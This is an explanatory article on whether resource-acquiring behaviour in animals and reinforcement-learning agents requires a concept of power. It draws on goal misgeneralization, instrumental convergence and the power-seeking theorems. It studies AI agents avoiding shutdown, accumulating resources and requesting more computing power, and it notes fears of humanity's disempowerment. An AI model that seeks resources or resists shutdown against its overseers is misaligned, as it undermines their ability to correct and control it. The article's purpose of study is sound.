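# Does resource-acquiring behaviour in learned agents require any concept of power?

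## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Resource-acquiring behaviour is behaviour that regularly increases the resources an agent holds or controls, whatever causes it. A resource is anything an agent can gain or hold that helps it reach further outcomes, such as food, a tool, a territory, money or computing time. Many animals behave this way, as do some computer programs that learn by trial and error. The behaviour matters to AI researchers because several authors expect capable AI systems to gather resources almost regardless of their goals. This is often called "power-seeking", where power means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. (Control over others is social power, which is narrower.) It is not obvious that an agent needs a concept of power to behave this way, although the word "seeking" suggests that it has some idea of what it is after.

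*Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts* (Jacobs and Liman, 1991) describes how eight hand-raised squirrels took turns burying nuts in a mesh-covered enclosure at a Princeton field station in the autumn of 1984. Each squirrel first ate shelled hazelnuts for about 23 minutes, until its appetite slackened. The observer then handed it whole nuts one at a time. It usually ate some and buried the others, spending a little over two minutes on each, until it had buried about ten. The habit is probably largely innate, and it is useful in the wild. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) explains that hoarding converts a seasonal surplus into a resource spread more evenly over time. But the tame squirrels that Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1956) kept in Germany also regularly stole Christmas-tree ornaments and hid them just as their species hides nuts.

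The other case is a program that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes of keys and locked chests and rewarded it only for opening chests, which used up one key each. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys had no use.

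An observer could describe both the squirrel and the program as storing resources for later use. What must either have in mind for that description to be true of its behaviour? The ornaments and the surplus keys suggest that the answer may be "not much", but they don't settle it, because a squirrel that fully understood what a store is for might still mistake a glass ball for a nut.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

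An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an agent to get as much of a numerical reward as possible.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle room of a three-room corridor. The left room holds a key, which the agent picks up on entering. The right room holds a locked chest, which opens if the agent arrives with the key. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Nothing else gives a reward.

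A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. A good policy for the corridor has three lines: in the middle without the key, go left; in the left room, go right; in the middle with the key, go right. Following this policy already counts as resource-acquiring behaviour, since the agent picks up a key in every game.

A value function is an agent's learned estimate of the total future reward it can expect from a situation. Designers usually discount later rewards; suppose each further step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Under the good policy, the middle room is then worth 1 when the agent has the key, because the next move opens the chest. The left room is worth 0.9, and the starting position, which is the middle room without the key, is worth 0.81. The difference of 0.19 between the two values for the middle room is in effect the value of holding the key,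 although the designer attached no reward to keys and none of these numbers represents what a key does.

Model-free learning is one way to arrive at such numbers. The agent learns from reward which actions or situations are good, and its designers have not built it to predict what the world will do next. In a simple version all the estimates start at zero. After each move the agent shifts its estimate for the situation it has just left, *s*, some of the way (say half) towards the reward *r* it received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the situation it has reached, *s′*:

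$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,r + 0.9\,V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose the agent takes the right path by chance in three games running. In the first game, only the estimate for the middle room with the key changes, rising to 0.5. In the second, the estimate for the left room rises to 0.225, because that room leads to a situation that now has some value. In the third, the estimate for the starting position rises to about 0.1. Value spreads backwards from the chest to the key, then to the step before it. The same corrections strengthen the moves that produced them, so the agent fetches the key more and more reliably.

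A model-based agent, by contrast, has a world model, which is internal information it can use to predict the consequences of its actions. For example, it can predict that going left yields the key and that going right with the key opens the chest. It tries out sequences of moves in the model and carries out the best one.

The two agents are indistinguishable in ordinary games, but they behave differently if someone permanently unlocks the chest. Once its model includes that change, the model-based agent walks straight to the right. The model-free agent keeps fetching a key it doesn't need until it has happened to try the direct route often enough for new estimates to replace the old ones.

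Langosco and colleagues trained their maze agents on screen images using Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard model-free method. "Model-free" describes how the designers set up the learning and does not specify what a large network contains after training.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Keys in such a maze are worth having only for what they lead to. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes keys in a similar environment as having instrumental value and no intrinsic value. The idea that some means are worth having for nearly any end entered the study of AI with *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including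 self-improvement, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy, so having more of these resources would help with almost any goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in a now inactive online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI safety, uses that argument as its central example.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form and its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claims that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals (the things it pursues for their own sake) and in a wide range of situations. He predicts that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things, because the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise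 the instrumental reasons it has.

By itself, the claim about usefulness covers only an agent's goals and circumstances, not what goes on inside it. The key in the corridor is useful to any agent that wants the chest open, even one that has never noticed the key. Usefulness also varies with circumstances. Bostrom grants that agents without an easy way to gather or convert resources may find it not worth the effort, and that a latecomer may find that its rivals already possess everything within reach. By contrast, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to check and recheck its count, if acquiring them had no drawback that mattered to it.

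The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the claim about usefulness. He used decision theory to model an agent whose desires are picked at random, and concluded that most of the items on Bostrom's list, including resource acquisition, are not convergent. Critics reply that these models leave out the relevant kind of action, which is putting oneself in a better position to pursue one's goals later. This dispute is about which means help with which ends, and settling it need not show what an agent must represent in order to acquire resources.

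Omohundro's word "drive" makes the two matters easy to confuse. Bostrom objects that it suggests something like a human urge, which willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals, but nobody would say the typical taxpayer has a drive to file one.

### Plane tickets and computing power

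Arbital makes a similar point about aeroplane passengers, who buy a ticket because they want to go somewhere and expect it to get them there. It presents a deliberately bad argument that, since everyone on board bought a ticket, they must enjoy buying tickets and would probably take another if offered one. The passengers need no separate motive for buying tickets, least of all one that operates whether or not there is a trip to make.

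The article also gives a semi-formal version. Let *U* be a score for how well the agent's final goal turns out, π a policy, and *X* the set of policies that involve acquiring resources. An agent that is good at reaching its goal will choose, or behave as if it had chosen, the policy with the highest expected score. To call *X* convergent is to claim that for most goals this best policy happens to lie in *X*:

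$$\big(\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \pi\,]\big) \in X$$

Arbital suggests 90 per cent of reasonably simple goals as an arbitrary threshold for "most". The formula does not require *U* to contain a term for resources. Such a term could even do harm, since a machine built to make paperclips might then keep raw material that it should be turning into paperclips.

A pure planner therefore drops a means as soon as it no longer serves the goal. A strong chess program protects its pawns most of the time but gives one up when that makes checkmate more likely. Explaining its play by a drive to protect pawns would lead us to predict the wrong move in those positions. The maze agent kept collecting keys that had no chest to open, so by this test it resembles the imaginary passenger who likes buying tickets. The Arbital article allows for such cases. Humans are curious even about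 things they have no use for, and the article traces separate drives of this kind to a long ancestry of creatures that learned by reinforcement before any of them could plan.

The ticket argument shows only that someone can buy a ticket without any special fondness for tickets. The passenger still knows what a ticket is and what will follow from buying one, which is a good deal of knowledge.

According to a later passage in the same Arbital article, an agent does not automatically see acquiring computing power as a useful strategy unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more of its goals when it runs on more resources. This seems demanding, since the agent needs concepts of itself and of hardware, and must grasp a causal link between them. But the next sentence of the article describes how an agent might learn the behaviour without this understanding. Programmers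 might add computing power, the system might then do better at its goals, and training would reinforce whatever policies were connected with the change, so that the system repeats them.

Suppose a scheduling program occasionally, for no particular reason, sends its operators a request for more processors. When they agree, the schedules improve and the reward rises, which strengthens the program's tendency to send requests. After enough rounds, it requests processors regularly, and an outsider would say that it seeks computing power. This can happen without the program holding any information about what a processor is. Arbital calls the pattern "pseudoconsequentialist" because the behaviour looks like a choice made for its consequences but has been shaped by past reward.

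An agent can come to acquire the same resource in two ways. An agent that plans needs to know what the resource does, but doesn't need a separate liking for it. An agent shaped by reinforcement can do without that knowledge, and may end up with something very like a liking. The article claims only that reinforcement "could arrive at a similar end", and it cites no case where this has happened with computing power. The central question is how similar the end would be. If the operators stopped reading requests and opened an account from which the program could rent processors itself, a planner that understood the account would start renting, while the program with the reinforced habit would keep sending requests.

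### Three questions in one

"Does it need a concept of power?" combines three questions that can have different answers. All three concern representation, meaning an internal state that carries information about something and that the agent uses to choose what to do.

Must the agent represent power? In the corridor, this would require an internal state that tracks how much the agent could bring about, across many possible goals, with the key and without it. Knowing that the key leads to the chest would not count. Neither corridor agent has such a state. The model-based agent predicts what a key does for its single goal, and that is enough to make it fetch the key every time.

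A weaker requirement is that the agent represent resources as a single category, grouping a key, a coin and a spare battery together as things worth having for what they make possible. An agent could do this without estimating its overall power. It could also lack the category and learn a separate value for each kind of item, in which case it would place no value on a new kind of item until it had learned one from experience.

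In the corridor, the agent does not need to represent anything about the resource. The rule "left once, then right twice" picks up the key and opens the chest every time, and an agent can follow it just by counting its steps. The rule fails as soon as someone moves the key. Langosco and colleagues used a computer to generate new mazes so that an agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. An agent that reliably reaches keys in these mazes must at least respond to where they are, though it may still not know what a key is for.

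People can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another, in either direction. Someone who shows that an agent needs no concept of power may conclude that there is nothing inside the agent worth looking for, and someone who finds a learned value for keys may report that the agent seeks power.

The difference affects what we should predict an agent will do. An agent that has only learned to value keys will keep gathering them after they stop being useful, and will walk past an unfamiliar tool. But an agent that works out what things are for may take a new kind of resource the first time it would help. The difference matters as much for detection, because a researcher who searches a network's internal activity for a concept of power could find nothing in an agent that acquires resources through many separate habits.

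## What would count as having a concept of power or of a resource?

A researcher has to decide what would count as having a concept before looking for one in a squirrel or a trained network. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, and the same animal can meet some but not others. A less contested starting point is how much information about a resource an agent holds and uses when it chooses what to do.

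This reference uses its own five-level scale only to sort agents, and no theory of concepts depends on the scale.

- Level 0: nothing inside the agent stands for the resource. The corridor agent that counts its steps picks up the key in this way.
- Level 1: the agent detects a cue that goes with the resource, such as a smell or a colour, and responds to it.
- Level 2: the item has a learned value for the agent, or the agent tracks how much it needs or already holds.
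- Level 3: the agent predicts what it can use the item for.
- Level 4: the agent has a general concept, which extends to new kinds of thing.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds sugar by alternating straight runs with random tumbles. It compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier and tumbles less often while the level is rising, so it tends to drift towards the source. Julius Adler showed in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that it also swims towards some chemicals it can hardly metabolise, and that mutants unable to use a particular sugar still gathered where that sugar was. This behaviour is at level 1 because the bacterium responds to the cue whether or not the chemical benefits it.

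A lever-pressing rat's level depends on its training. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Christopher Adams let some rats earn 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever and others 500. He then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the pellets by following the pellets with an injection that caused illness. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, the aversion reduced pressing in the briefly trained rats but had little effect on the heavily trained ones. The briefly trained rats fit level 3, because they seem to have predicted what pressing would bring, while the heavily trained rats fit level 2 at most.

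A beginner at chess learns that a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, and can protect material using that list alone (level 2). A competent player protects a rook because of what it will do later in the game (level 3). The world champion José Capablanca promoted a variant with a piece that moves like either a bishop or a knight, and an experienced player could estimate its worth before ever using one. Within chess, this looks like level 4, though the ability need not carry over to food or money.

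An investor who keeps a tenth of a fund in cash for opportunities that haven't appeared yet is at level 4. The investor has no particular purchase in mind but expects some use for the money to turn up, and would accept a credit line instead, even though it looks nothing like a banknote. A miser with the same balance might be at level 2.

An agent can reach level 3 without level 2, like the air passenger who isn't fond of tickets. It can also be at different levels for different things, as most people probably are with sweets and money.

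At level 4 there are two concepts to look for. The concept of a resource is a single category that includes coins, keys and batteries. The concept of power covers the agent's whole position, including its health, skills and freedom to move. A student who picks a degree because it keeps more careers open is comparing how much power, in this sense, each degree would give them, though they may not gain any objects by choosing it.

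### Criteria for having a concept

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. They discuss pigeons that Richard Herrnstein and colleagues had trained to peck according to whether a picture contained a tree. The birds responded correctly even when the picture showed only part of a tree, or something that resembled one, such as celery or a vine on a wall. But a person can learn to sort distributors from other engine parts by shape alone, and we wouldn't say they have the concept of a distributor. Knowing what a distributor does would help them pick out one with an unfamiliar shape, and perhaps reject a part that merely looks like one.

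Their clearest negative case is the ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, whose workers carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. The workers respond to chemical traces of decay, and will carry off almost anything an experimenter has daubed with oleic acid, including a living nestmate. In an ordinary nest, oleic acid is a reliable enough sign of death for the ants to recognise dead ants, though they do not recognise them as dead.

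Allen and Hauser suggest two testable marks of a concept. An animal that has one should be able to use information from various senses in a range of situations, and to change what it treats as evidence. People, for example, once treated a missing pulse as proof of death, but since resuscitation became possible they have treated it only as a sign. A squirrel would show the first mark if it learned from a nut's weight that the nut was empty, and then didn't bury or defend it. It would show the second if it stopped relying on weight after weight proved unreliable. This would be good evidence that the squirrel had a concept of an edible nut, but a concept of a resource would also have to apply to things other than nuts.

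It is hard to tell whether an animal has such a general concept when observers see only a collection of particular habits. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, holds that a single episode can't be interpreted and that researchers must look for patterns of behaviour across whole classes of sensory input. Under his "unity condition", they can credit an animal with a concept when that concept helps to unify the class of situations in which the animal behaves in a certain way. The example is food-getting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993), discussing this condition in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that theorists will disagree about whether a concept unifies the behaviour or is just inflated shorthand for a list of separate reflexes.

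Suppose a jay stores acorns, pine seeds and beetles. "It stores food" and "it has three storing habits" fit these observations equally well, but they lead to different expectations about a fourth food. Bennett and Dennett agree that researchers may trust the broader description if they have reason to think that evolution or learning has given the animal a mechanism that tends to produce appropriate responses to new cases. That mechanism could still be fairly simple. A jay that stored anything oily would store most new foods without being any closer to having a concept of resources.

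Gareth Evans set a more demanding standard, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. So an animal that can think that this nut is a resource and that the branch over there is wet must also be able to think that the branch is a resource. Learning to value nuts does not by itself give an animal this ability. A weaker constraint would require only that a concept combine with some others. A maze agent that can represent a key in any part of the maze might then count as having the concept of a key, but still not that of a resource.

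Elisabeth Camp argues in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) that a thinker should be able to recombine concepts and also to call up thoughts that its present surroundings don't trigger. *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals* describes a middle ground that Camp grants to animals capable of instrumental reasoning (reasoning from ends to means), and adds two intermediate grades, "lean" and "robust" spontaneous recombination. A crow that sees food in a tube and flies off to fetch a stick it left behind a wall would belong somewhere in this middle ground, because the food prompts its search for a tool but nothing in view shows it the stick. An investor with spare cash can think about how to use it without seeing either a problem to solve or the means to solve it.

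Donald Davidson would deny that the crow has any concepts. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out his main argument: anything with propositional attitudes (states such as believing or hoping that something is so) has language; animals have no language; so animals have no propositional attitudes. Davidson defends the first premise, which is the controversial one, by arguing that a believer must understand that a belief can be mistaken, and that this understanding depends on communication. Murphy's course page *Donald Davidson* illustrates the role of communication with two monkeys that respond to each other's alarm screams. When one mistakes a lion for a gazelle in poor light, the other sees an example of a wrong response. A monkey living alone could make the same error and suffer for it without being able to think that it had made a mistake. On this view, a squirrel that buried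 a glass ball would have no beliefs about food unless it could come to regard burying the ball as a mistake.

Roskies finds this argument unsound. Davidson would credit a silent person with beliefs, and animals also do many things that make sense as the product of beliefs and desires. The argument also depends on the phrase "concept of belief", which has a demanding reading and weaker ones. Given the research on children and animals, she argues, at least one premise is false whichever reading is used throughout. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning partway through, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

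By Davidson's criterion, no squirrel or jay has a concept of anything. Squirrels store food, so acquiring resources would require no concept, and no experiment would be needed to show this. Evans's generality constraint, in its full form, leads to much the same conclusion for most animals. By a lenient criterion, which requires only sorting things correctly, pigeons have a concept of trees and ants have a concept of death. Most resource-acquiring behaviour would then involve a concept of the item, though not a concept of resources in general. Two researchers using different criteria could therefore agree about every experiment and give opposite answers. On the scale, the lenient criterion is met at about level 1, and the marks that Allen and Hauser propose are met at about level 3. For the concept of a resource, the full generality constraint requires level 4, and Davidson's criterion also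 requires language.

### Free-floating rationales and Morgan's canon

A behaviour can have a good reason at any level, including level 0. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983), from which New Savanna's *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) quotes at length. His example is a ground-nesting bird that feigns a broken wing when a predator approaches, which lures the predator away from the nest. Dennett says a true deceiver would have to think that the predator will soon find the chicks, that it would chase an adult only if it expected to catch one, and that a fake injury would create that expectation. He considers it extremely unlikely that any bird thinks this. Birds perform the display because natural selection favoured it for fooling predators, although nobody had that effect in mind.

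The rationale still helps with prediction. Eye spots on a moth's wings work by deceiving predators' eyes, so Dennett would not expect them where bats are the only hunters. Similarly, a biologist might expect more hoarding species where winters are lean. But the biologist could not infer from this that a particular squirrel would stop burying nuts if it were moved to an enclosure with food all year. Predicting that requires knowing what inside the squirrel produces the behaviour.

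New Savanna accepts Dennett's account of the bird but objects to the term "free-floating rationale", which seems to treat a reason as a thing that exists out in the world. It instead describes the rationale as a concept in human minds that corresponds to a real pattern of interaction between bird, nestlings and predator. On both accounts, the reason isn't in the bird. For a trained agent, reward can play the role of natural selection. In the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, collecting the scarce keys made sense regardless of what the agent represented internally.

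A traditional rule in psychology, stated by C. Lloyd Morgan in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), is not to explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by putting his head between the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him hit on the trick by accident and improve over about three weeks, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

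Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, an agent belongs at the lowest level that fits its behaviour. This is a useful check on wishful interpretation, but the simplest explanation is not always the likeliest. Suppose a jay meets five unfamiliar kinds of useful object and takes all five. If it had only separate habits and some curiosity, it might take each with a probability of 0.5. With a general concept the probability might be 0.9. The observations are then about 19 times as probable on the second hypothesis:

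$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.5^5} \approx 19$$

Even someone who initially thought separate habits ten times as likely as a concept should now favour the concept by nearly two to one. These numbers are invented, and in practice people would argue about them. But Morgan's canon doesn't allow for this calculation, because separate habits can always explain the five choices somehow. It is also unclear what makes an explanation simple, since one general concept may be simpler than thirty habits. Simon Fitzpatrick argues in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008) that researchers should follow the evidence and withhold judgement when it favours neither explanation.

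### Power and social rank

Some animals represent something people ordinarily call power. In *Hierarchical Classification by Rank and Kinship in Baboons* (2003), Bergman, Beehner and colleagues studied wild baboons in Botswana. Females inherit rank from their mothers, so whole families outrank other families. The researchers played recordings from a hidden loudspeaker that imitated a quarrel, with one female's threatening grunts and another's screams. Normally the lower-ranking female screams. When the recordings implied that a female had beaten one from a higher-ranking family, listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for longer than after an ordinary quarrel or an apparent reversal within one family. They seem to know who ranks above whom and which of them are related.

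This is a representation of social power, of who gives way to whom among familiar individuals. A listening baboon doesn't need to estimate how many different goals either female could achieve, and nothing suggests that it groups rank with food or tools as something useful to have. High rank may well be a resource for a baboon, because it often brings access to food, but a baboon can track rank without representing it as a means to anything. Power in the broader sense also doesn't require an inferior, since a hermit with tools and stored food has some.

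### Tests that separate the levels

In this example, an agent collects keys and opens chests for a reward. The table gives the result each level predicts when an experimenter changes one thing.

| Test | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the contents of chests worthless | Repeats its routine | Still goes to keys | Still collects keys until their learned value falls | Stops once it knows | Stops, unless keys may have other uses |
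| Supply more keys than chests | Repeats its routine | Goes to every key it detects | Keeps collecting, or stops at a set stock | Stops when it has enough for the chests | May keep a reserve |
| Make keys open doors instead of chests | Repeats its routine | No change | No change until new rewards alter the values | Uses keys on doors once it knows | As level 3, and may look for other chest-openers |
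| Offer a crowbar | Ignores it | Ignores it unless it shares the cue | Ignores it until it has led to reward, or takes it for its likeness to a key | Takes it if it knows the use and has a chest to open | May take it with no chest in view |
| Read out an internal state, then alter it | No state for keys | State for a key's look or position | State for a key's value or the number held | State linking keys to chests | State shared by different kinds of resource |

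Levels 0 and 1 look alike in several rows. Moving the key distinguishes them, because the agent with a fixed routine walks to where the key used to be.

The first test works only if the agent has no chance to learn from new rewards, which is why Adams left the lever disconnected. The choice of what to spoil also matters, because if nuts themselves begin to make a squirrel ill, even a level 2 squirrel will avoid them once its learned value for nuts has fallen. Hunger can also confound the result, since a well-fed rat may press less simply because it tracks its need for food. A better design therefore uses two foods and spoils only one.

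An agent at almost any level might collect more than it presently needs, so a surplus is weak evidence of which level it has reached. The maze agent that gathered useless keys did what a level 2 agent would do, but a level 3 agent that can't tell how many chests remain would also collect more keys than it has a known use for. A cautious investor likewise holds more money than any known purchase requires.

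For the third test, the experimenter must show the agent the new use without rewarding it, for example by letting it see a key open a door with nothing it wants behind it. If the agent later fetches a key as soon as something it wants is behind such a door, a learned value for keys cannot fully explain the behaviour.

Offering the agent a crowbar is the most direct behavioural test for level 4. But many animals approach anything new, and an agent may take the crowbar because it is metallic, like a key. The distributor example suggests adding a control object that looks like a key but opens nothing. An agent that chooses objects by their function should prefer the crowbar once it has seen what both can do. To separate level 4 from level 3, the experimenter must also offer the crowbar when the agent has no reason to expect a chest.

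In several of these tests, the telling result is that the agent does nothing, which can have more than one explanation. Allen and Hauser faced this problem in a thought experiment in which researchers play a dead infant's distress call to its mother, a vervet monkey. Ignoring the call would be the best sign that she recognised the death as final, but she might also not have heard it or might have mistaken it for another infant's call. An agent that walks past a surplus key may also not have seen it, so the experimenter needs to show that it still responds to keys when they are useful.

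The last test examines the network's internal activity, starting with a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a particular piece of information from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and it counts as a representation here only if the network does. The researcher therefore also changes the internal state and checks whether behaviour changes. If the researcher raises the state that seems to carry a key's value, a level 2 agent should work harder for keys even when there are no chests left to open. Altering the state that links keys to chests should change what a level 3 agent does with keys. At level 4, changing the shared state should affect how the agent treats coins, batteries and keys alike.

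A state that represents power would have to track how much the agent can do, which can change while its holdings stay the same. Suppose someone locks the agent in a bare room with all its keys, none of which fits the door. The agent can now do far less with the same keys, so a state that tracks its power should fall, while one that tracks its holdings should not change.

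## Do the theorems on power-seeking assume an agent that represents power?

The main theorems on power-seeking do not assume that an agent represents power. They compare what would be best for many different goals in a given environment. The agents they describe do not need the definition of power that the proofs rely on.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call an action power-seeking if it leads to states where the agent has more power, whatever produced the action. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to pursue resources and power and others who thought this expectation came from treating machines like people.

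They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, and its present state and action fix the probability of each next state. They treat each way of attaching rewards to the states as one goal, and their measure of power averages over these goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the agent's current state. The discount factor γ, which was 0.9 in the corridor, can be any number between 0 and 1. *R* is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and *V\** is the total discounted reward that the best policy for *R* would collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution that the theorist chooses.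 The fraction (1−γ)/γ only rescales the result, so that a reward of 1 at every later step, which adds up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ), gives a value of 1.

### A fork with four endings

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Left leads to an end state, where it stays for good. Right leads to a hub, from which it can enter any of three other end states. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

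In the left end state, the agent has no choices and collects the same reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the state's POWER is 1/2. From the hub, the agent can pick the largest of three rewards. The probability that all three are below *x* is *x*³, so the largest is 3/4 on average, and the hub's POWER is 3/4.

For a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, only the end state matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are reached by going right, so going right is best in 3/4 of cases. For a less patient agent, the reward at the hub also matters. The share falls to 72.5 per cent when γ is 0.9, and to one half when only the next step's reward counts.

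Suppose the left end state is worth 0.3 to one particular agent, and the three on the right are worth 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The agent can follow its best policy with two one-line rules, "go right" at the fork and "take the exit worth 0.9" at the hub, which puts it at level 0 on the scale. The theorist had to average over countless reward functions that this agent doesn't have to work out the hub's POWER, but the agent itself need not contain that average.

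In the remaining quarter of cases, a patient agent does best by going left, into the state with less POWER. An agent that represented POWER and tried to maximise it would go right every time, even when its designers put the best reward on the left.

POWER also doesn't account for what an agent knows. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say you have the power to win. They therefore define a variant that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about.

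### What the symmetry argument proves

The figure of 3/4 depends on drawing the rewards independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any distribution, by examining the effect of swapping rewards.

If the four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order and the agent is very patient, left is best in six of the 24 possible orders, those with the 4 on the left. Swapping the 4 with any of the three rewards on the right makes right the better choice, and these swaps produce the other 18 orders. The set of all reorderings is called an orbit. "Most" in the theorems means that in every orbit, the larger set of options is the better choice under at least as many reorderings as the smaller set.

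The argument applies only in environments where the agent's options after going right include a copy of its options after going left. Shutdown often meets this condition because designers usually model it as a single state that the agent can't leave. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, when the player is about to run into a ghost, most reward functions over the game's states favour turning away, because death leads only to one "game over" screen while survival leaves thousands of possible endings.

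These results are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture from them, but do not prove, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources. A resource often adds options, since an agent with a key can usually do whatever it could do without one and can also open a chest. But fetching the key takes time, so it can be a detour for an agent whose best outcome doesn't require it. Their paper has an example of a similar detour, in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first route is best for only a third of reward functions. The first route offers more destinations, but it delays an agent whose best destination lies on the other route.

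### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that learn

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is "retargetable" from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if every setting that makes it choose the smaller set has rearrangements that make it choose the larger one. If each such setting has *n* of these rearrangements, and no two settings share any, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one.

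In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. An agent that values these at 10, 5 and 0 runs into the ghost, but it survives if the 10 is swapped with either of the other values. Two much cruder procedures also meet the condition. One picks an outcome at random. The other reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if it is 1 and survival otherwise. Neither has a goal, let alone a concept of power, yet both "tend to seek power" in the sense of the title. The condition does exclude a procedure that chooses death whatever its setting.

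For agents that learn, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple and picks up keys, swords and other items. Suppose the designers reward the agent for each item it holds at the end. If a learning algorithm can explore several rooms but the resulting agent stays in the first because a key earns a higher reward than a sword, training with the two rewards swapped produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. An older algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room, whatever the item rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that very capable agents may pursue internally represented goals using a model of their environment, but they label this as speculation and their theorems don't depend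 on it.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours or disfavours, which they model as a reward function. Several goals can fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent rewarded for reaching it could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end of the level. They assume that the goal is drawn at random from all those under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

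The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose carrying on gives it access to *n* states that it can revisit indefinitely, while it can collect the shutdown reward only once. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its shutdown reward with the reward of any one of those *n* states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training equally well because the agent never visited any of these states in training. At least *n*/(*n*+1) of the compatible goals therefore favour carrying on, which is 90 per cent if *n* is nine. The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions, non-negative rewards, a patient agent, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it knew in training.

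The agent in this proof represents a goal, which could be as simple as reaching a coin, and the proof gives it no representation of power. However, the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its goal in states it has never visited. An agent that had only memorised "go right" would do this only by luck. To do it reliably, an agent would need some way of telling where its actions lead in unfamiliar surroundings, which is more than level 0.

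### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into a claim about what is useful ("Goal Realization") and a prediction that many intelligent agents will pursue it ("Goal Pursuit"). Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Fears of catastrophe depend on an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

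Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour from rearrangements of its goals. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Most rearrangements of these values would favour staying on, but the agent maximises the values it has. In another example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, without making him more likely to commit one.

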